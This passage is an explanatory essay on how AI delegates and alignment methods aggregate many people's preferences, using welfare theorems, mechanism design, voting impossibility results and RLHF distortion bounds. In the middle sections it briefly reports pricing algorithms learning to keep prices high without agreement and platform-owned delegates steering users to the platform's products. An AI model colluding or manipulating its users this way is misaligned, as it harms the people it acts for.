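The first welfare theorem holds however unequal people are at the start. Suppose Bill owns 90 per cent of the land and computing and Rose owns 10 per cent. Bill does most of the spending, so 70 per cent of all spending goes on land, and land costs $7/3$ times as much as computing. He ends with 1.93 units of land and 1.5 of computing, and she ends with 0.07 and 0.5. Trade makes both better off, and Rose's utility rises from 0.2 to 0.31. But Bill's tastes count for nine times as much as hers in setting prices. A market among billions of people can be efficient while giving the values of poor people very little weight.

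Economists usually answer with the second welfare theorem, by which a suitable reallocation of what people own at the start can lead to any efficient outcome (Hadfield and Koh, 2025, *An Economy of AI Agents*). This theorem requires somewhat stronger conditions than the first. However, the reallocation makes the rich worse off, so it isn't a Pareto improvement, and they wouldn't agree to it however easy it was to bargain.

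*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their delegates would use to bid in an auction for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority slots for urgent tasks. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought a division fair if nobody prefers another person's bundle, including any unspent currency, to their own. If everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, the division passes this test, because anyone who preferred another bundle could have bought it. With equal starts, Bill gets a utility of 1.14 from his own bundle and would get 0.66 from Rose's. When he starts with 90 per cent, the division fails the test, because Rose gets 0.31 from her own bundle and would get 1.6 from his.

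Tomašev and colleagues say that the scheme would need more protection for people who have no delegate or don't want one, and checks that each account belongs to a different person. They also want regulators to control the exchange of the scheme's credits for ordinary money. They don't resolve the tension between equal budgets and efficiency. A poor user may want to sell credits for cash, and a rich one may want to buy them. A ban on such sales keeps budgets equal by blocking trades that both sides want, so the outcome may not be Pareto-efficient.

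Equal budgets also don't make delegates equally good at bidding. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable AI systems negotiate better deals for their users. They fear a feedback loop in which wealth buys better delegates, which then bring in more wealth. This advantage would be limited in a competitive market, where everyone faces the same price and has nothing to negotiate. It matters more when each price is negotiated separately, as in the example of the street and the truck, and cheap delegates would make such negotiations more common.

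Krier replies that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's and that delegates will become similarly cheap. Until then, he proposes that governments provide vouchers or a basic allowance of computing. Shahidi and colleagues agree that copying software costs almost nothing, but note that a delegate's performance may depend on how much computing it uses, in which case its price could rise with the stakes. The comparison with phones is therefore more convincing for parking disputes than for lawsuits or house purchases.

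Delegates can also misjudge what their principals want. Hadfield and Koh argue that this doesn't distort prices if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But delegates that run on copies of the same few models may well make the same mistakes. If every delegate in the exchange with equal starts overstates its principal's weight on land by 0.1, the price of land rises to one and a half times that of computing. Bill's true utility falls from 1.14 to 1.02 and Rose's rises to 1.26, because he buys land and she sells it. The outcome is also no longer efficient, since a further trade could make both better off. ARIA treats coordination as a separate problem from alignment and expects to make progress on it even with "misaligned" agents. That may be true of contracts that neither side can break, but such a contract doesn't help a principal whose delegate agreed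 to the wrong terms.

### Congestion, enforcement and market power

Requests that take little effort to send can overwhelm the people who receive them. When AI can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, applicants send many more. Shahidi and colleagues note that employers then spend more on screening and find it harder to pick the right person. As with the congested AI service, each sender ignores the burden on others. A reader commenting on Krier's essay on the website of its publisher, the Cosmos Institute, made the related objection that some transaction costs are useful because people's willingness to bear them reveals what they really want.

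Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring costs back, for instance by charging for each post. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents for access. A fee is less wasteful than an hour spent writing a cover letter, because somebody receives the money. But it is a weaker signal of interest when people's wealth differs, since a rich applicant can pay it without caring much about the job.

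The Coase theorem also assumes that people keep their agreements. Krier relies on escrow accounts and reputation for small deals and on courts for the rest, so his proposal needs a state. He concedes that a government can break its own promises because no higher authority can enforce them. He also concedes that the state should prevent some acts, such as releasing a pathogen, rather than let anyone set a price for them. Another reader objected that the owner of a more powerful delegate could trick the payment system or bribe the enforcers.

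Tomašev and colleagues would give delegates tamper-evident credentials that record their conduct and that regulators can revoke. Automated monitors would watch transactions, a second automated layer would freeze suspicious ones, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. This addresses the speed of AI markets but leaves open who pays for the damage. Hadfield and Koh observe that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control, which may describe much of what a delegate does after a vague instruction. One alternative is to let AI agents own assets that a court can seize. Records are also an incomplete solution, because in a model Hadfield and Koh cite, cooperation always breaks down if long-lived players can manipulate their own records.

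Market power threatens the condition that everyone takes prices as given. Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level in repeated simulated markets, without any agreement between their owners. A user's delegate may also belong to the other side of the trade. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish delegates that people bring to a platform from those the platform provides, which may steer users towards the platform's own products. Krier expects competition to eliminate disloyal delegates because users can switch very easily. This would require platforms to admit outside delegates, which Shahidi and colleagues warn they may not do.

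Cheaper coordination might reduce trade. Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using markets is costly, and it can be cheaper to direct work inside a company than to negotiate for each piece of it. AI lowers the cost of bargaining between firms, but it may also lower the cost of running a very large firm. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms that operate in many industries. They add that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers. Whether AI leads to billions of small bargains or a few very large companies depends partly on which cost falls faster.

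## What proofs stand against an efficient equilibrium?

Trade and bargaining end efficiently only under certain conditions, and several theorems describe what happens when those conditions fail. Together they can look like a proof that billions of people with different values will never reach an efficient outcome, but they make three different claims:

- In some games every equilibrium is inefficient, as it is when Bill and Rose meet only once.
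- Even if people can choose any rules they like, no rules may be efficient, voluntary and self-financing, because people can hide what they want.
- People may be able to reach agreement, but only with more communication than they can afford.

### A public good that nobody pays for

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) uses a game in which each of $N$ people decides whether to contribute to a public good. Each person's payoff is the share of people who contribute, minus a fixed amount, say 0.4, if that person contributes. Each person gets 0.6 if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does.

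One contribution raises the share by $1/N$. With two people, this is worth 0.5 to the contributor, more than the cost, so both contribute. With three people, it is worth 0.33, less than the cost, so nobody contributes. Not contributing is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. In a population of eight billion, even someone who valued the good a million times as much as everyone else would not contribute.

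Concern for others could change this. A contribution is worth a total of 1 to the population, so people in a large population will contribute if they give everyone else's payoff at least about 0.4 times the weight of their own, which is a high weight to give eight billion strangers.

### Firms that automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe a similar problem among $N$ identical firms in one industry. Firm $i$ chooses what share $a_i$ of its $L$ tasks to automate. Automating a task saves $s$, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also puts a worker out of a job, and the industry loses $\ell$ in sales because that worker has less to spend. All firms sell at the same market price, so they share this loss equally. Automation also gets harder as a firm does more of it, at a rate $k$. The firm's profit is

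$$\pi_i = \Pi_0 + L\left(s\,a_i - \ell\,\bar a - \tfrac{k}{2}a_i^2\right),$$

where $\Pi_0$ is its profit if nobody automates and $\bar a$ is the average of all firms' choices.

Each firm bears only $\ell/N$ of the loss it causes. The equilibrium choice and the choice that would maximise the firms' combined profit are therefore

$$a^{\text{eq}} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k}, \qquad a^{\text{joint}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k},$$

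as long as both lie between 0 and 1. The first formula doesn't contain the other firms' choices, so it gives a dominant strategy. A firm that foresees the harm perfectly will still automate just as much.

Suppose there are seven firms, the wage is 1, the AI costs 0.3 per task and $k=1$. Workers spend half their income on the industry's product, and new jobs or benefits replace 30 per cent of lost wages. Then $s = 0.7$ and $\ell = 0.35$.

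| | No automation | Best joint choice for the firms | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Gain in profit per task | 0 | 0.061 | 0.016 |
| Workers' income per task | 1 | 0.755 | 0.545 |

In equilibrium, the firms lose about three quarters of the profit they could have gained from automation, and workers are also worse off than if the firms had jointly chosen how much to automate. Workers would do best with no automation, so they and the firms would still disagree about how much to reduce it.

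However, this model counts only profits and wages, measured in money. In its basic version, total output stays the same, so lower spending lowers prices and buyers outside the industry get more for their money. The claim that over-automation harms everyone leaves these buyers out. The result also depends on laid-off workers earning less than before. If they move to better-paid jobs, $\ell$ is negative and firms automate too little.

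Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that free negotiation would not solve the problem. A firm can bargain with its own workers over severance pay, but most of the lost sales fall on rival firms outside that bargain. The firms could also bargain with one another. If six of the seven agreed to maximise their combined profit, each would automate 40 per cent of its tasks while the seventh stayed at 65 per cent. The six would gain 0.048 per task and the seventh 0.091. The seventh would get only 0.061 by joining, so it has a reason to stay out.

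A contract that takes effect only if all seven firms sign would remove this temptation, because each firm would then choose between 0.061 and 0.016. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that firms cannot observe how much their rivals automate, so they cannot enforce it. Automation is also hard to reverse, so punishing a cheat later would not undo the damage. They conclude that the obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs. But transaction costs include the cost of enforcement, and a contract that was cheap to enforce would solve the problem. Their argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that the Coase theorem's conditions hold in this industry, but it does not refute the theorem.

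The paper proposes a tax of $\ell(1-1/N)$ per automated task. In the example, the tax is 0.3 and reduces automation from 65 to 35 per cent. A tax authority can demand payroll records that rivals cannot see. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not reduce automation in the basic model, because neither changes whether automating one more task is profitable.

### Hidden valuations

The firms in this model know one another's payoffs, but people who bargain often don't. This lack of information can prevent an efficient outcome even if contracts are perfectly enforceable.

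Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller and a buyer who each privately know what an object is worth to them. Their valuations are independent, and either person might value the object more. They prove that if both people use their private information in their own interest, no trading rule can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider subsidises the trade or someone expects to lose by taking part.

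Suppose Rose owns a painting that Bill might buy, and its value to each of them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each names a price, and if Bill's is at least as high as Rose's, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, Bill bids low enough and Rose asks high enough that they trade only when the painting is worth at least 1/4 more to him than to her. If it is worth 0.6 to him and 0.4 to her, he offers 0.48, she asks for 0.52, and they don't trade. On average they get 84 per cent of the possible gains from trade, and no other voluntary rule does better without a subsidy.

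A rule could make honesty the best strategy for both of them. Bill would pay Rose's stated valuation of 0.4 and Rose would receive Bill's stated valuation of 0.6, so neither could change their own price by lying. But someone else would have to supply the missing 0.2, which is the entire gain from the trade. According to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, the theorem holds because, in general, people need a reward for acting on their true valuations, and the gains from trade don't cover it.

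The theorem has exceptions. It assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* describes natural cases where this assumption fails and efficient trade is possible. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study when efficient trade is possible with two assets instead of one. In 1987 Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer proved that partners who start with equal shares in an asset can always transfer it to whoever values it most. So when valuations are private, initial ownership can affect efficiency as well as wealth, contrary to the Coase theorem.

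The problem is much worse in large groups. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. Each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them, and these values are independent. Under mild conditions, the probability that the group makes an efficient yes decision falls to zero as the group grows. This can happen even if everyone knows that a yes would be efficient.

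In a large group almost nobody is pivotal, meaning almost nobody's stated value changes the decision. Suppose a public good costs 0.4 per person, and each person values it at 1 or 0 with equal probability. The average value in a large population will be about 0.5, so the good is almost certainly worth building. A voluntary scheme can't charge people who value it at 0, so the others must pay about 0.8 each. But any of them could claim to value it at 0, pay nothing, and almost certainly get the same decision.

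Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which an honest answer of 1 raises the probability of building, compared with an answer of 0. The scheme can't charge a person who values the good at 1 more than $\Delta$ on average, or they would do better to lie. Since half the population pays, it raises at most $0.5\Delta$ per person. If it builds with probability $P$, its expected cost is $0.4P$ per person, so it can break even only if

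$$0.4P \le 0.5\Delta.$$

$\Delta$ is largest when the rule is to build only if at least about half the population answers 1. It then equals the probability that everyone else's answers split evenly.

| Population | Largest possible $\Delta$ | Largest possible $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 8% | 10% |
| 10,001 | 0.8% | 1% |
| 1,000,001 | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| 8 billion | 0.0009% | 0.001% |

With 101 people, the good is worth building about 98 per cent of the time, but no voluntary scheme that pays for itself can get it built more than 10 per cent of the time.

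The theorem is a serious difficulty for Krier's proposal that AI delegates bargain on everyone's behalf. Delegates make negotiation cheaper, but the theorem already assumes that negotiation is free. Delegates that could prove what their principals want would solve the problem, but a person who values the good would save money by using a delegate that understates how much they value it.

Several schemes avoid this result by dropping one of its assumptions. A government can tax everyone 0.4 and build the good, but this leaves people who don't value it worse off. If the group can exclude people who don't pay, which is possible for a toll road but not for clean air, a fee of 0.9 would raise about 0.45 per person and cover the cost. People might also agree to a scheme before they know their own values, when each expects to gain 0.1 on average. If people's values are correlated, a scheme can use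 one person's answer to check another's.

### The cost of reaching agreement

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much communication $N$ agents, some human and some AI, need to agree on $M$ objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents have different information and different prior beliefs about the true state. They agree if, for every objective, their expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$, except with some small probability $p$.

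Nayebi's protocol deals with one objective at a time:

1. The agents take turns to announce their current expected score along a network that connects them all.
2. Those who hear an announcement rule out the states that are inconsistent with it. As long as the agents disagree, someone learns something new within a number of messages proportional to $N$.
3. After a number of messages proportional to $N^2D$, where $D$ is the number of possible states, the agents have a common prior, a shared set of starting beliefs.
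4. They reason from this common prior and keep announcing their expected scores until these are close enough.

In total, agreement takes at most on the order of

$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2p^2}$$

messages. This is an upper bound. Nayebi also proves a lower bound: for some objectives and beliefs, every possible protocol needs at least on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. Twice as many objectives double this bound, and twice as many agents quadruple it.

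For eight billion agents and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the lower bound is about 7 gigabytes per agent for each objective, leaving out an unknown constant. That is far more than a person could read, but a computer could handle it. The upper bound contains $N^7$, which is about $2\times10^{69}$. With billions of agents, the polynomial terms separating the two bounds determine whether the task is feasible, although Nayebi describes the bounds as closely matched up to those terms.

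In one natural class of protocols, where each message can shift beliefs only by a limited factor, the number of bits required also grows in proportion to the number of states, $D$. A world with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states. Agents with limited computing power may need exponentially more time. Nayebi calculates that even two such agents with one objective could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe if they had to pass for perfectly rational reasoners. But that figure is an upper bound for one protocol, so a better method might be much faster.

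Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that developers should choose a small set of objectives. However, the lower bound is a worst case that applies to some combination of objectives and beliefs, and real people may have enough in common to agree much faster. On the other hand, his model assumes honest, rational agents, and he points out that noise and strategic lying can make agreement harder.

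More fundamentally, an efficient equilibrium doesn't require agreement, so the bound doesn't rule one out. Bill and Rose gain from swapping caps because they want different ones. Nayebi's agents also all use the same scoring functions and differ only in the scores they expect, so the framework models disagreement about facts better than it models conflicting desires. The bound is most relevant to a group that has to settle on one set of objectives for a shared AI system.

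### Repeated games

The main reply to the public-good problem is that people usually deal with one another more than once. According to the folk theorem, if players care enough about the future, observe one another well enough, and some technical conditions hold, then almost any outcome they can jointly bring about is an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided it gives each player more than the worst payoff the others could force on them. The players don't need to share any values, so under these conditions an efficient equilibrium can exist even among billions of people who want different things. But many inefficient outcomes are also equilibria, including the one in which nobody ever contributes, and the theorem does not predict which one people will reach.

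Bill and Rose's strategy of cooperating until someone cheats can also work in the public-good game. A person who stops contributing gets almost 1 in that round and 0 in every later round, instead of 0.6 in each. Contributing is the better choice if the discount factor $\delta$, the weight that people give to the next round relative to this one, is at least about 0.4, whether there are a thousand people or eight billion.

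This arrangement breaks down in large groups if people make mistakes. Suppose each person accidentally fails to contribute once in every thousand rounds. A group of ten gets through a round without a mistake 99 per cent of the time, but a group of ten thousand does so only 0.005 per cent of the time. Cooperation in the larger group collapses almost immediately whatever any one person does, so nobody in it has a reason to contribute.

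Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how much information a society needs to avoid this. Let $C$ be the number of bits per round that public information conveys about what individuals did. If mistakes are independent, cooperation is impossible when $(1-\delta)N/C$ is large. With $\delta = 0.99$ and eight billion people, $C$ has to be at least on the order of 80 million bits, or ten megabytes. Computers can easily handle that much data, but collecting it requires monitoring individuals' behaviour. Random audits can be enough if people are somewhat more patient than this condition alone requires.

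Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove that punishing everyone together is hopeless in large groups, because the patience it requires grows exponentially with $N$. Large groups that do cooperate tend to punish cheaters individually. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of Quebec's maple syrup cartel, which monitors the sales of its more than 7,000 producers and can have rule-breakers' syrup impounded.

Privacy makes such punishments harder. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2014) considers public signals that reveal almost nothing about any one person. For a fixed discount factor, people then behave in every round roughly as they would if they played the game only once. Anonymity is a related problem, because people can't single out a cheat they can't identify. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky) studies a prisoner's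 dilemma between randomly matched strangers, some of whom may always take the same action. Cooperation is impossible under a condition on how many such players there might be.

Online platforms deal with this by giving people ratings, but a cheat can often come back under a new name. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, explains that a platform then can't make a cheat worse off than a newcomer. Platforms can discourage cheats from starting again by giving newcomers worse terms until they have built up a record, but this also penalises honest newcomers. AI agents could make monitoring cheaper, but they may also take on new identities more easily than people, so their overall effect on cooperation is unclear.

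### What nobody has proved

No theorem can rule out an efficient equilibrium in every model with many AI systems and billions of people, because some of these models have one. Examples are a competitive market that meets the conditions of the first welfare theorem and the repeated public-good game with patient players and perfect monitoring. Arrow's theorem, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and Sen's liberal paradox only limit what procedures can achieve, so they don't rule out an efficient equilibrium.

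A more relevant impossibility theorem would cover a world where people hide their values and can't exclude one another from public goods or monitor one another well. It would have to hold for every institution people could set up, including governments that tax without unanimous consent. Mailath and Postlewaite come close to this for public goods, but their result depends on giving every person a veto.

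## What happens when one AI system serves many people who disagree?

A single AI system that acts for many people can choose an efficient outcome without everyone's consent. But it has to find out what people want, and they may have reasons to mislead it.

Fickinger and colleagues start from the assistance game, in which one robot helps one human and doesn't initially know the human's preferences. Both have the same payoff, so the human does best to teach the robot as clearly as possible. In a multi-principal assistance game, the robot tries to maximize everyone's combined reward, but human $i$ cares only about their own reward, $R_i$, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

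Suppose Bill, Rose and their neighbour Sam share a system that will build a clinic, a school or a park. Each of them rates every option from 0 to 10, and the system builds the one with the highest total. These are their true ratings:

| | Clinic | School | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Rose | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Sam | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | **20** | **10** |

If everyone is honest, the system builds the school. But if Bill rates the school 0, its total drops to 13 and he gets the clinic. He gains 3, while Rose loses 7 and Sam loses 1. If Rose expects this, she can rate the school 10, which raises its total to 16, and the system builds the school after all. Her lie cancels the effect of Bill's, but the system has learned little about what either of them wants.

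The same thing happens if the system infers preferences from behaviour. Fickinger and colleagues show that, for one common family of learning methods, a computer can quickly work out the most effective misleading behaviour, in which a person acts as if they like or dislike something more than they do. Their real-world example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Pranksters sent it extreme messages, and within a day it was posting racist comments.

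### What voting rules cannot do

The system could ignore how strongly people feel and use only their rankings. Suppose the population consists of three equal groups:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | clinic | school | park |
| Group 2 | school | park | clinic |
| Group 3 | park | clinic | school |

Two thirds of people prefer the clinic to the school, two thirds prefer the school to the park, and two thirds prefer the park to the clinic. Whichever one the system builds, a majority would prefer one of the others. All three options are Pareto-efficient, so the problem is how to choose among efficient outcomes. The mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud calculated in 1952 that if everyone ranks three options at random, a very large group has such a cycle about 9 per cent of the time. With more options, cycles become more likely.

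Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is not specific to majority voting. He considered rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of at least three options into a consistent ranking for the group. For a finite number of people, no such rule meets all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
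- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences the group follows whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use rankings alone. Adding up utilities avoids the theorem if one person's utility can be compared with another's, but people can then exaggerate their preferences.

Rankings don't remove the incentive to lie either. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule always picks one winner, at least three options can win, and nobody can gain by misreporting their ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship. In 1978 Gibbard extended this to rules that involve chance. If nobody can gain by lying under such a rule, it must be a lottery over simpler rules, in each of which either one person chooses from a menu or only two outcomes are possible.

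One example is random dictatorship, in which the system picks a person at random and builds that person's favourite. Nobody gains by lying, but Bill and Rose can each expect only 5.7 and Sam 3.7. All three would be better off if the system built the school, which would give Bill and Rose 7 each and Sam 6 for certain.

These theorems apply to rules that must work for every possible combination of preferences. Honesty is easier to achieve when preferences have some structure. If the only question were how large to make the school, and everyone preferred sizes closer to their own ideal, the system could choose the median of those ideals. Someone who wants a school larger than the median would gain nothing by asking for an enormous one.

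### Learning from people's own work

Fickinger and colleagues propose a way around Gibbard's theorem that makes lying costly. People first work for themselves and keep what they earn. The robot watches them, infers their preferences and then acts for everyone. The authors call the mechanism "collegial" if people get a large enough share of their rewards from their own work. If person $i$ takes action $a_i$ and the robot then does $r$, the person's payoff is

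$$c\,R_i(a_i) + R_i(r),$$

where $c$ is the importance of the person's own work relative to the robot's.

Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$ and that each person and the robot take one action. Someone who works in a way that isn't best for them loses at least $c$. The most they can gain by influencing the robot is $M$, so lying never pays if $c > M$, however the robot combines what it sees. For rewards that are not whole numbers, the condition is $c > M/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between anyone's best and second-best reward. (A person with two equally good ways of working can still pick the one that influences the robot more.)

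This is a demanding condition. With the ratings in the table, $M$ is 10 and the smallest gap is Sam's, at 1, so people's own work would have to matter to them more than ten times as much as the system's decision. That may be realistic for a robot that learns a trade from people who make their living from it. But a powerful AI system's decisions could matter much more to people than the examples they give it, and Fickinger and colleagues prove that when the examples matter little enough, the impossibility theorems apply again. When the examples matter an intermediate amount, the mechanism helps somewhat. In a vote with three people and three options, a third of possible preferences give someone a reason to vote strategically, and setting $c = 1$ reduces that share to a ninth.

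People's work also reveals only their favourites. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the middle option has the highest total value, but neither would choose it while working alone. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot reward people for each option only the first time they choose it. Impatient people would then work through the options from best to worst, which would reveal their full ranking but not how strongly they prefer one option to another.

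### Weighted sums and shifting weights

Even a system that knew everyone's preferences would have to decide how much weight to give each person. The classic argument for adding up utilities is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) cite for this purpose in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. The theorem states that if individuals and society both rank risky prospects in line with expected utility theory, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions.

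The theorem doesn't specify the weights. With equal weights, the system builds the school, but it builds the clinic if Bill's weight is more than $8/3$ times each other person's. People can also increase their influence by exaggerating, since tripling all of one's ratings has the same effect on the total as tripling one's weight.

Fixed weights are inefficient if people disagree about facts as well as values. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed this for two people who share a machine, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates it with a cake. Suppose a robot will divide a cake between Bill and Rose. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Rose is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bill is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

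If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Rose when the cake is red and to Bill when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both prefer this bet, but a robot that maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights will not choose it. Such a robot splits the cake if the weights are roughly equal, and gives one person the whole cake regardless of colour if they are very unequal.

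Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-efficient system must evaluate each person's prospects using that person's own beliefs. After it has made observations $o$, it must also give person $i$ a weight proportional to

$$w_i \times P_i(o),$$

where $w_i$ is the starting weight and $P_i(o)$ is the probability that the person's original beliefs gave to those observations. If Bill and Rose start with equal weights and the cake is red, Rose's weight becomes nine times Bill's. When people share the same beliefs, the weights never change and Harsanyi's fixed sum is the result.

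Small differences in belief can lead to large differences in weight over time. Suppose an event happens 60 per cent of the time, and Rose expects that rate while Bill expects 50 per cent. If they start with equal weights, Rose's will typically be about 7.5 times Bill's after 100 observations and more than 500 million times his after 1,000. A system that observes as much as modern AI systems do could therefore end up serving only the people with the most accurate beliefs, even though being well informed doesn't make someone's interests more important.

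The cake example also shows how weak this kind of efficiency is. The bet gives one person 30 and the other 0, whereas splitting the cake gives them 40 in total. Bill and Rose both prefer the bet only because each expects to win. Critch and Russell assume that the two know they disagree and still don't change their minds. They also note that the benefits depend on people keeping the agreement once they know who lost. They worry that countries unable to agree on a policy for a shared AI system may race to build separate ones, so they see value in a system that both sides find attractive in advance.

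### Language models trained on pooled preferences

Developers of language models already combine many people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a single reward model to all the comparisons, as if they came from one person. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

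Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this procedure is equivalent to a voting rule called Borda count. With enough data, the reward model ranks answers by the average probability that a rater prefers each one to another answer. An answer's place in the ranking therefore depends on which other answers it is compared with, which violates Arrow's second condition.

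Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps Americans from low-income families pay for college. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from an answer that discusses the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 10. The average gain is 1.2, but users prefer an answer without the grant in four out of five comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. They also find that the method works well if raters' differences from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer, because the reward model then ranks answers by average utility.

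When each rater always picks the answer they prefer, no method can recover average utility in every case, because comparisons then show which answer someone prefers but not by how much. If raters are less consistent, their choices contain some information about strength, since people make fewer mistakes when they care more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this helps. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method actually achieves, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose what they prefer. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

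$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 |

For large $\beta$, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice this minimum. Developers usually require the trained model to stay close to the original one. Under this requirement, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ or have no upper limit, depending on how developers choose the pairs. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the minimum even with this requirement. It looks for a random mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats on average in comparisons. In the cycle of clinic, school and park, it would choose each with probability $1/3$. These distortion figures are worst cases, so typical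 losses may be much smaller.

A language model can give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method that achieves the minimum distortion in every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees, its average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Personalised answers remove much of the conflict when each person's answer affects only that person, but Bill and Rose need a single answer about what to build.

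Raters can also lie. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that with one existing method, a single rater can reduce average welfare almost to zero by falsely claiming to care strongly about a feature of the answers that doesn't matter to anyone. They then use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with $k$ raters, any method that never rewards lying achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, or 0.1% for 1,000 raters.

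Their own method gives up on perfect honesty from raters and uses medians, as in the example of the school's size. It estimates how much each rater cares about each feature of an answer and takes the median for every feature, so extreme claims have little effect. The model must be able to adjust each feature without affecting the others, which rules out many real trade-offs, such as between detail and brevity. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. One term in the bound on lost welfare is proportional to $k/\sqrt{n}$, where $k$ is the number of raters and $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, so $n$ has to grow faster than $k^2$ for that term to shrink. The method may do better than its bound, but the bound guarantees little for a population of billions.

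Wojtowicz and colleagues keep people from exaggerating in another way. In one of their mechanisms, people in effect vote separately on every choice the model will face, and each vote counts the same however strongly the person feels. If each person's utility adds up across these choices, nobody gains by lying, and the model does what everyone wants whenever they all agree. But the students who need the Pell Grant would still lose the vote, because their stronger preference gives them no extra weight.

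All these methods assume that raters have stable preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often don't, and may make up an answer on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets, the majority's judgement about whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

### Objectives that bid for influence

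In all the models so far, a rule combines people's preferences into one decision. Economists also study common agency, in which several principals each offer the same agent payments that depend on what it does. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston developed the theory in 1986. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a language model that has already been trained. The principals in this case are $J$ objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than people.

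The game takes place each time the model chooses its next token, which is a word or part of one:

1. The user gives each objective $j$ a weight $w_j$, and a reward model gives each candidate token a score $q_j$ on that objective.
2. An algorithm sets a bid for each objective on each token. The bid can't be negative or exceed the weighted score $w_jq_j$.
3. The model shifts probability towards tokens with high total bids, but a penalty with strength $\tau$ keeps it close to its original probabilities $\pi_0$.
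4. Each objective's payoff is its expected weighted score minus its expected bid, and the algorithm looks for bids that form a Nash equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium probabilities $\pi$ and the total bids are unique, so the user always gets the same behaviour from the same weights. They also state that these probabilities maximise

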